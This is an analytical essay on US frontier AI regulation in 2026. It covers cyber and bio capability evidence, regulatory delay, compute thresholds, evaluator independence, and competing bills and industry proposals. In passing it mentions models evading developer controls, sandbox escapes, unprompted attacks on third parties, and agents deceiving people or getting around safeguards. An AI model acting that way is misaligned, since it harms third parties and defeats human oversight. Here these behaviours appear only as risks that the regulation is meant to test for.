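Outside evidence supports much of Anthropic's account. The UK's AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving quickly, in a summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview around 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of the Institute's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

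It's less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI points out that Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, with up to $100 million in credits. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the tools they had used before.

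Sceptics also noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as an early version of Mythos Preview, and no cyber catastrophe had followed. Third Way, which supports mandatory vetting, conceded in August that catastrophic harm from AI was still theoretical, but said the capabilities were real. There is good evidence that models could now enable worse cyberattacks than before, but much less evidence about how often anyone will use them that way.

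### Biological weapons

The argument relies more on forecasts for biology than for hacking. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks, but he cited no biological result comparable to the Mythos tests. Third Way counted bioweapons among the harms that were still theoretical. Laboratory work is messier than programming because a person has to handle materials, wait for experiments, and may not know why one failed. If Naam is right that models cope badly with messy work, his objection is stronger for biology than for hacking.

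Amodei worries that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured before anyone can receive it. Weak evidence of biological capability could therefore justify more caution than equally weak evidence of hacking ability, but a law based on weak evidence would still be more likely to target the wrong thing.

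### Harm to outsiders and permanent releases

If a criminal used Larch to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients would bear most of the loss, while Larch's maker would keep the revenue from its other customers. This gives the company less reason to spend money on safety than the public would like. Companies still have some incentive. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview. But Anthropic chose how much weight to give other people's losses, and a competitor could have chosen differently.

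Outsiders also receive much of the benefit. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, reported that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. A rule that delayed every release would also delay work like this, so risk to outsiders doesn't by itself justify holding a model back.

The effects of a release can also outlast it. Switching off a model won't recover data that someone has already used it to steal. When Anthropic described its findings in April, over 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, partly because the company had found them only in the previous few weeks. If Anthropic had published the weights that day, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws before the owners fixed them, and no regulator could have recalled the model.

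### The arithmetic of delay

If capability doubles every *d* months, and a rule takes *L* months to have any effect after lawmakers decide what it should cover, models will by then be 2^(L/d) times as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind. With a doubling time of 6 months and a delay of 18 months, they would be 2³, or eight, times as capable.

An 18-month delay is realistic. Illinois's audit requirement, for instance, starts almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. If METR's doubling times held, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold in 18 months with the long-run doubling time of 196.5 days, and about eighteenfold with the 131-day doubling time.

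The result is very sensitive to both numbers, since halving the doubling time or doubling the delay squares it. If the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic cut a doubling time of six months to three months, models would be 64 times as capable after 18 months instead of eight times.

But this calculation measures capability, not harm. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long will not necessarily cause eight times as much damage. It might cause no more if attackers are limited by money or fear of arrest, or a hundred times more if it can now finish an attack that earlier models always failed partway through. Fithian also found that, even on METR's own scale, equal multiples are not equal steps in difficulty.

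The calculation also doesn't show that the gap widens in relative terms. If the doubling time and the delay stay the same, every new rule lags capability by a factor of eight, in 2036 as in 2026, although the absolute gap grows. The ratio grows only if safeguards improve more slowly than capability. If capability doubles every *d* months and some measure of safeguard strength doubles every *s* months, the ratio changes by a factor of 2^(t/d − t/s) over *t* months. For example, if capability doubles every 6 months and safeguards every 12, then after three years capability is 64 times greater and safeguards are 8 times stronger, so the ratio has grown eightfold. If safeguards also double every 6 months, the ratio stays the same, and if they double faster, it shrinks.

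Nobody has a good measure of *s*. In cybersecurity it might be close to *d*, because defenders can use the same models. Anthropic hopes that Project Glasswing will help give defenders a lasting advantage. However, a model can find a flaw much faster than thousands of hospitals and power companies can install the fix. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like Mythos's became widely available, system owners would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. In biology, *s* is probably longer. The law has mostly changed slowly and has sometimes been weakened, as when New York dropped its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

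Governments can sometimes act in less than 18 months. President Trump signed his executive order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and ten days later, as Third Way recounts, the government used export controls to suspend access to another Anthropic model. The order asked for voluntary cooperation and the suspension was an emergency measure against one company, so neither is much like a certification system.

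### Amodei's case on timing

Amodei supported disclosure laws in 2025 and binding rules a year later, and he explains the change with a version of the argument that the gap grows with capability. He starts from the Collingridge dilemma: people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He adds Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well. A government may therefore miss the real danger if it acts early, or be unable to control it if it waits.

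He proposed disclosure to address both problems. If companies had to publish their tests and report serious incidents, the public and scientists could see the risks as they developed, and lawmakers could later use the evidence to write narrow rules against the worst of them. By June 2026, he thought Mythos had shown that the risks were "clearly here", and he judged that even governments' early responses were at least a year behind AI's progress.

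This is a sensible way to handle a technology that nobody understands yet, but his evidence supports only part of his conclusion. Of the four dangers in his testing proposal, Mythos made only cyber risk definite. He said only that biological risk and AI autonomy might come soon. His own rule was that binding law should wait until a danger has a clear shape, and three of the four arguably did not meet it when he wrote. METR's November assessment has since strengthened the case for including automated research.

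He could reply that testing is how people find out whether a danger has arrived, and that a country that waits for a biological equivalent of Mythos will then have to wait for its legislature to act. That reply is good, but it would have been nearly as good in 2024, when he had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

He similarly thinks that models might come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon. He would save stronger measures until then, while preparing to respond more quickly. If the preparations don't shorten the delay, the stronger rules will again take effect when models are several times more capable than the ones that prompted them.

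Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the essay would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Those accusations are a reason to examine who could afford to comply, but they don't affect whether models are advancing faster than safeguards.

### Why fast progress also makes rules obsolete

Rapid progress is an argument for acting soon, but it also makes fixed rules go out of date. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own safety policy. He thinks that when a company commits to a rigid list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the list turns out to miss some of the largest risks. A legislature can't easily rewrite a statute in weeks, as a company can with its own policy.

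METR's tests aged quickly too. It introduced its larger set of tasks in January 2026 and added the 16-hour warning in May. If a law passed in January had used those tasks to decide which models needed extra safeguards, within four months regulators would have struggled to tell the strongest models apart. Compute thresholds also go out of date as algorithms improve. An opponent of approval could therefore accept every premise about speed and still conclude that a licensing law would be out of date on the day it took effect and hard to repeal.

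Defenders of the argument can answer that passing the law and updating its tests are separate delays. A legislature has to pass the law only once, which may take 18 months or more. If the statute sets the goal and lets an agency change the tests, only the time needed for each update matters after that. If capability doubles every 6 months and each update takes 3 months, models would be about 1.4 times as capable as the tests assumed, instead of eight times. This requires an agency that can update its tests in 3 months. Even Third Way warns that developers release models every few months while bodies like the FDA can take years to act.

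Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes making some of the tightening automatic. He models this on Basel III, the international banking standard that lets regulators make banks hold more capital during a credit boom. For AI that companies use internally, he would track how fast capability was rising across the industry. When the rise accelerated sharply, developers would face stronger controls, such as more independent testing, tighter network isolation and slower deployment. He would measure these surges over weeks or a few quarters, to match how quickly AI changes.

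Part of the calculation is a score for how much damage a misaligned model could do, which multiplies its effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. If Larch, with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, is rated 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, its score is 6 × 10²⁴. If its maker then connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.4, the score quadruples and the required safeguards increase, without any retraining or change in the law.

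Mehta proposes this as a voluntary pilot that could later become law, and he has not yet calibrated it. The autonomy scale could also miss rapid progress, which the system is meant to detect, because he defines it relative to the most autonomous system seen so far. The leading model therefore always scores 1, and if every company's models became twice as autonomous together, their scores wouldn't change. He would add dangerous-capability results and benchmark trends to the industry-wide index, which should capture some of the progress the score misses, as long as the benchmarks still contain tasks that the best models can't do.

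## How certification graded by capability would work

Supporters of certification usually begin with an analogy to other dangerous products. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He thinks AI should have something like the FAA, with the power to block or reverse a release that doesn't meet its standards.

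Competition between developers strengthens the analogy. A company that spends two more months on safeguards can lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so even a careful company has a reason to hurry. If every developer has to pass the same test, a careful company loses far fewer customers this way, at least to rivals under the same law. A company can't hold its rivals to the same test through its own policy, however good that policy is.

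Certification would also set rules for something the US government already does. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recounts that in June the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Under improvised orders and private requests, developers have no published safety standard to meet, and outsiders can't easily tell whether officials treated two companies alike. This is probably the best argument for a statute, because it should appeal even to people who distrust regulators. They can answer that the government should stop improvising and not license anything either, but an administration that has seen what Mythos can do seems unlikely to agree.

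In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, they call these the minimum for a federal law. They argue that under voluntary transparency commitments, companies disclose only what they choose to.

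Certification assumes that testers can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, which is disputed. How many models should go through it is also an open question. The FAA examines every new type of airliner, but developers release models every few months, and most are no more dangerous than those already on sale.

### Three tiers

A graded system would divide models into tiers by capability, with stricter requirements at each higher tier. In the simplest version, developers in the lowest tier publish their test results and safety policies. In the middle tier, an independent evaluator examines the model and the developer's account of its risks. In the top tier, the developer also needs the government's permission. California's SB 53 already resembles the lowest tier. Anthropic's legislative proposal belongs mostly to the middle tier, and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced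 in December, belongs to the top tier.

Certification graded by capability is attractive because it limits long delays to a few models. Suppose developers finish 100 models a year above some compute threshold, five are dangerous enough to need approval, and approval takes 60 days. The delays would total 300 days if only those five had to wait, compared with 6,000 if all 100 did.

But evaluators in the middle tier have to find the five dangerous models. If they miss one in five, then on average one dangerous model a year goes on sale without any official having looked at it. Graded systems therefore depend heavily on how they sort models, because a cheap, fast test at the sorting stage could let a dangerous model skip the careful test later. Developers would also have a reason to keep a model just under the threshold, or to test it less thoroughly than they could.

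Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published alongside Amodei's essay in June, suggests that governments could also grade the rules over time. They might begin with light enforcement and reconsider as models improve and more organisations learn to evaluate them. This is sensible if the government does reconsider, but a legislature that has just passed one AI law may not want to start on another.

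### What brings a model into the system

Most proposals first sort models by training compute. The usual estimate is six operations per weight per token. Processing a token takes two operations per weight, because the network multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more. For Larch, the total came to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

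Many large models use only some of their weights on each token, and for these the formula should count only the weights used. If Larch used a tenth of its weights on each token, its training would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's current threshold of 10²⁶. It would still have a trillion weights and might be just as good at hacking.

Later training can raise the figure again, and a law that counted only the original training run would leave out this extra computation. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, using about two operations per weight per token, and then learns from them, using about six more. If the original version of Larch, which uses all 10¹² of its weights, went through 5 × 10¹² tokens this way, the extra computation would be 8 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹² = 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the original run's total.

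Counting operations is difficult, but critics' stronger objection to compute thresholds is that training compute doesn't reliably indicate how capable or dangerous a model is. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a model as capable as Larch would need less than 10²⁵ operations after log₂(12), or about 3.6, years. A developer can get there sooner by training a small model on a large one's answers. Specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale, which is why President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Some models also do better on hard problems when given longer to work on them, which adds nothing to the training total.

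Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction brings in more harmless models and smaller companies. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million. Many start-ups could afford that, though they would also have to pay for staff and failed experiments.

Anthropic deals with this by adding a test of the company's size. Its proposed rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The size test exempts small companies, but it has little to do with how dangerous their models are. A start-up with no revenue that spent $900 million a year could train Larch and publish its weights without having any obligations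 under the proposal.

A compute threshold is easier to defend as a first filter than as a measure of danger. It only has to catch nearly every dangerous model, and capability tests can then identify which models need more attention. Anthropic accepts that adding a capability threshold may make sense as the cost of training a dangerous model falls.

Capability triggers also have a drawback, because someone must test a model to learn whether the law requires testing. If the developer runs this first test, it can use weak methods and stay in the lower tier. If the law requires an outside tester instead, every developer that might have a dangerous model will need one. Combining compute and capability triggers would reduce the problem, since compute would determine which models get the first test, but this would still miss dangerous models below the compute threshold. An agency could cover some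 of these if it had the power to require testing of a particular model, much as the European Commission can designate a model below its threshold.

### Which risks the tests cover

Anthropic would limit mandatory tests to the four dangers in Amodei's essay: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. It considers these severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Each year, the agency in charge would review which developers the rules cover, and Anthropic expects the list of risks may need to change too.

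Amodei would let the government block a model only for these four risks, and would add measures against political favouritism. If officials could refuse any model they considered bad for society, they could refuse one because it criticised the president. However, a model could pass under the narrower rule and still cause other kinds of harm, such as defrauding people on a large scale or encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves, which other laws would have to address.

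Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed covering a much broader set of risks in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. The federal programme in their bill would look for loss of control and attacks on infrastructure, but also for damage to civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. These are serious concerns, but a two-week laboratory test can't show how a model will affect wages.

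California's AB 1, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, makes a narrower addition. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the bill, *RTFB* (2026), it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk. This danger can arise entirely inside a company, so a test just before public release might come too late.

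### Who does the testing

The main candidates for evaluator are the government, private organisations that the government approves, and private organisations that the developer chooses. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, a House bill led by Lori Trahan, both rely on independent verification organisations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

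Anthropic's proposal starts with the third candidate. Within six months of the law's enactment, each covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then state in a published review whether it disagrees with the company's main claims. Confidentiality rules would stop it from revealing technical secrets but generally not from criticising the company.

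An evaluator that needs repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares in the developer. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests several remedies. Officials could license evaluators, rate them for rigour, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. An industry-wide fund could pay evaluators so that none depended on a single customer. Random assignment looks the most useful, because a developer that can't choose its evaluator can't reward a lenient one. In June, however, Anthropic listed it only as an option for agencies, particularly when the stakes are high.

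The company's next draft was weaker. In October, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found that evaluators could certify themselves and would face no licensing requirement or federal standards. It cites Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Developers could pay the evaluators directly, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. That condition would stop developers from paying for a favorable result, but a developer that disliked an evaluator's findings could still hire a different one the next year.

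ARI would have the government do the checking at first, because no private market for it exists yet, and gradually hand it over to approved private organisations if they prove good enough. The government would keep the authority to step in if those organisations failed. But it would have to find enough skilled testers straight away, which may be no easier than relying on private ones.

Evaluators who work inside a company all year can learn more than a team that visits for two weeks before a launch, which sees only the finished model and whatever the company shows it. They can see earlier versions, notice when staff start using a new model, and learn which test results worried people. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that AB 1 would put independent auditors inside companies too. But evaluators who share an office with the staff for years may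 also come to share their outlook, so a system of embedded evaluators probably needs to rotate them.

### What a model has to show

A standard has to turn test results into a yes or a no. Anthropic's standard is whether the developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards running. Because it covers models "as deployed", a certificate based on it would apply to the model together with its safeguards and the way customers access it.

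On the company's own servers, Larch might refuse most requests to attack a network, while a second program flags suspicious accounts for staff to shut down. An evaluator could reasonably pass that arrangement. If the company published the weights, anyone could remove the refusals and run Larch without the second program, so the same model could fail. A company would need a new certification decision if it switched between these two forms of release or relaxed the monitoring.

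However, "significant" doesn't specify a probability. One evaluator might accept a 1% chance of a disaster and another might refuse 0.1%, and neither could calculate the chance with much confidence. A usable standard would probably have to name the tests, the effort testers must make, and the results that count as failure. It would also have to state whether Larch must be safe in absolute terms or only add little to what criminals can do with models they already have. The second rule is less strict, and it becomes weaker each time a dangerous model comes out.

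The federal proposals differ most sharply on who writes these details. The SAFE draft would require models to meet standards set by the government. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards, which is one reason Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three. Its predecessor, a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, did define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

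The government can have the power to block a dangerous model without a binding standard, but developers then learn what counts as dangerous only when officials use that power. A binding standard lets developers prepare and lets courts check whether officials followed their own rules, though the standard might be wrong, or out of date by the time it applies.

### Who decides, and how a developer appeals

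The choice between a licence and a veto also determines who has to go to court. A company refused a licence has to challenge the decision, and its model stays off the market during the case. If the agency has to sue instead, it must prove its case, and the model may stay on sale meanwhile. If a lawsuit takes nine months and the company replaces its models every four months, an ordinary veto through the courts could easily come after the company has replaced the model.

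Anthropic's June proposal offers a set of options for this stage. An agency would look for one of four violations:

1. The developer didn't complete and publish the required documents or evaluation.
2. The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

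The agency could then seek fines, ban the developer from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests limits on this power. Congress could require the agency to go to court for any remedy, with a fast track or temporary orders for imminent dangers. A temporary order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A developer could also have a right to quick judicial review, and the agency would have to treat models of equivalent capability alike.

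One suggested limit would let the agency act only on the four violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. This makes sense as protection against an official with a grudge, but in some cases it would be a mistake, because it would also stop an official from acting on better information. Suppose an evaluator honestly misses an attack that Larch can carry out, and the National Security Agency finds it in a classified test. If the documents are in order and the evaluator was qualified, the agency would have no ground for action until somebody wrote a new assessment.

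By October, Anthropic had settled on narrow grounds for blocking a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a power to block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

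The "imminent" test is hard to apply to a model before release. Larch might make a devastating attack much more likely within the next two years, though nobody could name the attacker or the week, so a judge could accept that the danger was real and still find that it wasn't imminent.

According to Hashim, the Commerce Department would also have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. Hashim concluded that the bill arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, partly because it would prevent state legislatures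 and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it represented the June proposals. This is partly true, since the June document did offer court enforcement as an option. But in June the company wanted Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a rigorous federal regime, while the October draft would have overridden state frontier laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the criticism. Hashim traces the draft's caution to the company's experience of a hostile administration. The fear is understandable, but a law designed around the worst case may be of little use to a good regulator.

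### What follows release

An aircraft's certificate can lapse when the aircraft changes, and AI models change more often than aircraft do. Anthropic's proposal would require a developer to publish a new system card (a document on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) when it releases a model that is materially more capable than its previous ones in one of the four risk areas. The developer would also have to publish one when it offers a comparable model under materially weaker safeguards, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

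Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework. They would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as in California, under a similar definition that could again leave out some sandbox escapes. Fines would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, so a rich company would find them harder to ignore than New York's $1 million.

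Security needs continuing checks because a certificate offers no protection if someone steals the model. Under Anthropic's proposal, companies would regularly hire testers to try to break into their systems, and would tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses the testers found and whether the company had fixed them. Evaluators with access to a version of the model without safeguards would have to protect it as carefully as the company does. Otherwise, a testing requirement would give thieves more places to steal the most dangerous models from.

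If a problem appears after a model is released, the agency could restrict access to it, but not if the model's weights are open. Under a graded system, the agency would therefore have to be stricter with open-weight models before release or accept a risk that it can't reduce later.

### The proposals in December 2026

The table lists the main American proposals as of 8 December 2026. Its entries on the three federal bills at the centre of the current debate are based on Hashim and colleagues, and those on AB 1 are based on Mowshowitz and PYMNTS.

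| Proposal | Status | Who tests | How a release can be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Company proposal; Anthropic is revising a later draft bill | The developer, then an independent evaluator | An agency acts on set violations, possibly only through a court |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025; not enacted | The Department of Energy | A developer may not deploy unless it takes part in the testing programme |
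| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Not enacted | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |
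| California AB 1 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Independent evaluators inside the company | Emergency shutdown provisions, backed by penalties |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in an evaluation programme but, unlike a licensing law, would not require their models to pass. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and fine violators at least $1 million a day. A developer that submitted its model would have complied even if the resulting report was alarming, because the bill sets no minimum score. Its sponsors meant the programme to produce evidence for a permanent system, which Congress would consider later.

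The MONITOR Act goes furthest towards prior approval, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But they rate the SAFE draft as the strongest of the three. It would have government staff test models before a company deploys them even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let CAISI limit the pace of development.

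SAFE is the only one of the three current bills with a Republican sponsor. In the announcement of its outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" and leave room for states to add safeguards. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The earlier June draft behind the original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

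Stan reported that the Senate draft from September also included a duty of care, which generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. What counts as reasonable changes with what people know, so the duty adapts to new dangers without an amendment, but it gives a developer much less guidance in advance than a test with a pass mark.

None of these federal proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The MONITOR Act will be only a month old by then, but the timing may suit its supporters, who can use the December text as a starting point for negotiations in a Congress that the Democrats will control.

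California may move sooner. AB 1 would also lower the state's threshold to 10²⁵ operations and strengthen SB 53's enforcement. The Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and the state's Attorney General is a sponsor. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, expects it to pass in similar form once its authors fix some technical problems, but he wrote when the legislature had only just received it. He also reports that OpenAI employees have praised the bill, though they don't speak for the company.

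### Larch under two of the proposals

Suppose Congress enacts either Anthropic's June framework or the SAFE draft on 1 March 2027, and Larch's maker, which earns $2 billion a year from AI, finishes training on 1 October.

Under Anthropic's framework, the company has had to engage an outside evaluator since September. It tests Larch for the four risks and finds that the model can break into well-defended networks. It adds refusals and account monitoring, judges the remaining risk acceptable, and puts Larch on sale on 1 November with a system card that describes the results. The framework doesn't require it to wait for the evaluator. The evaluator mainly reviews the company's latest risk report, and if the company published one in September, the next isn't due until March 2028. The evaluator's published verdict on Larch could therefore come four months or more after the launch.

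If the verdict is bad, the agency can fine the company and stop it from deploying its next model. It can restrict Larch itself only in an extreme case. The framework is therefore less like the FAA's than Amodei's essay suggests, since the FAA reviews an airliner before it carries passengers, not months afterward. Congress could close most of this gap by requiring the evaluator to review each materially more capable model before its release.

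The SAFE draft would be much tougher once fully in force. Government evaluators already working on site would test Larch before the company's own programmers could use it. If Larch failed the government's standard, the company would have to improve the safeguards or retrain the model, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release. If Larch later attacked a hospital without anyone asking it to, the company would be liable. That rule might not cover the same attack if a criminal deliberately used Larch to carry it out, because the user would have intended it.

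But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, on 1 September 2028. If a model were finished in October 2027, the Secretary could halt it under an emergency power but do little else. The company would not have to host evaluators on site, and officials might not learn what Larch could do until the company told them. During those 18 months, Anthropic's weaker proposal would give outsiders more regular access to the models.

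## The case for an industry-funded standards body

Both of those schemes need an act of Congress to start. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a testing body that could open without one. He wants AI companies to provide most of the money and the federal government to oversee the work.

The body would write safety tests and run them with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security is at stake. It would also decide which models count as "Frontier-class", based on their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks rather than the compute used to train them. A model of any size would count if it scored high enough, and models below the threshold would be exempt. The rules could cover foreign and open-weight models.

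At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. Because the voluntary phase sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, a developer could submit a model on a Friday, release it on Monday and still comply.

The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk abilities, and look for attempts by AI agents to deceive people or get around safeguards. Developers would help design the tests at first, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret, since a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter, and letting the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

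Demis Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted a majority of the body's board to be independent and the body to be running before the end of the year. He called the government's June restrictions on Anthropic, which the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating to lift, "a bit of a wake-up call".

### How FINRA works

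Hassabis would model the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that regulates American stockbrokers. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join. Members fund FINRA through fees based on factors such as revenue, staff and trading, so it needs no tax money.

FINRA drafts its own rules but must file them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. Some minor changes take effect on filing. For most major changes, the SEC invites public comment and then approves or rejects the rule. If the SEC misses its legal deadline, the rule counts as approved.

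When FINRA's enforcement staff accuse a firm of misconduct, the case goes to a panel, usually of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, which can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public, because membership is compulsory. The SEC also inspects FINRA, and can amend its rules or remove its directors.

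FINRA's power over its members depends on SEC supervision. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled at an early stage of a lawsuit that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body that wanted to keep Larch off the market would also need the backing of a government agency. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) points out that only the SEC has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. That authority concerns securities, so compulsory testing of AI models would almost certainly need a new law.

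The body Hassabis proposes would also differ from FINRA in its daily work. It would spend much of its time testing products, whereas FINRA mostly supervises how firms behave and doesn't test each share before a broker sells it. His proposal borrows FINRA's funding and legal position more than its methods.

### OpenAI's blueprint and Altman's forum

In the plan it announced a month earlier in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed giving the testing job to the government. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. But its role would be "not to approve or block deployments", according to the blueprint as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. If CAISI missed a deadline for finishing its evaluation, the developer could release the model anyway.

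Khan (2026) concludes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If CAISI can run one full evaluation at a time and each takes 30 days, it can complete about 12 a year. Five developers that each finish a new model every four months would produce 15 models a year. At least three of them would then go on sale without a completed evaluation, even if everyone followed the rules.

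Both features have a reasonable defence. The deadline stops an understaffed agency from holding up a product indefinitely, and an official with a grudge can do no more than write a critical report. Ignoring a bad report could still be expensive, because OpenAI's blueprint would keep developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that had followed the rules. A hospital that Larch had attacked could cite CAISI's warning in court. Khan objects that the blueprint states this liability as a single principle and leaves Congress to turn it into a workable standard. By September, OpenAI had changed its position and was asking for requirements that models would have to meet.

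Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wants an international body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his plan as a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries and companies that complied would get access to frontier models and markets. This would fill a gap in any national scheme, but access is a useful incentive only while others need American models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which by Kahn's account almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that built a model for its own army would have even less reason to care about American customers.

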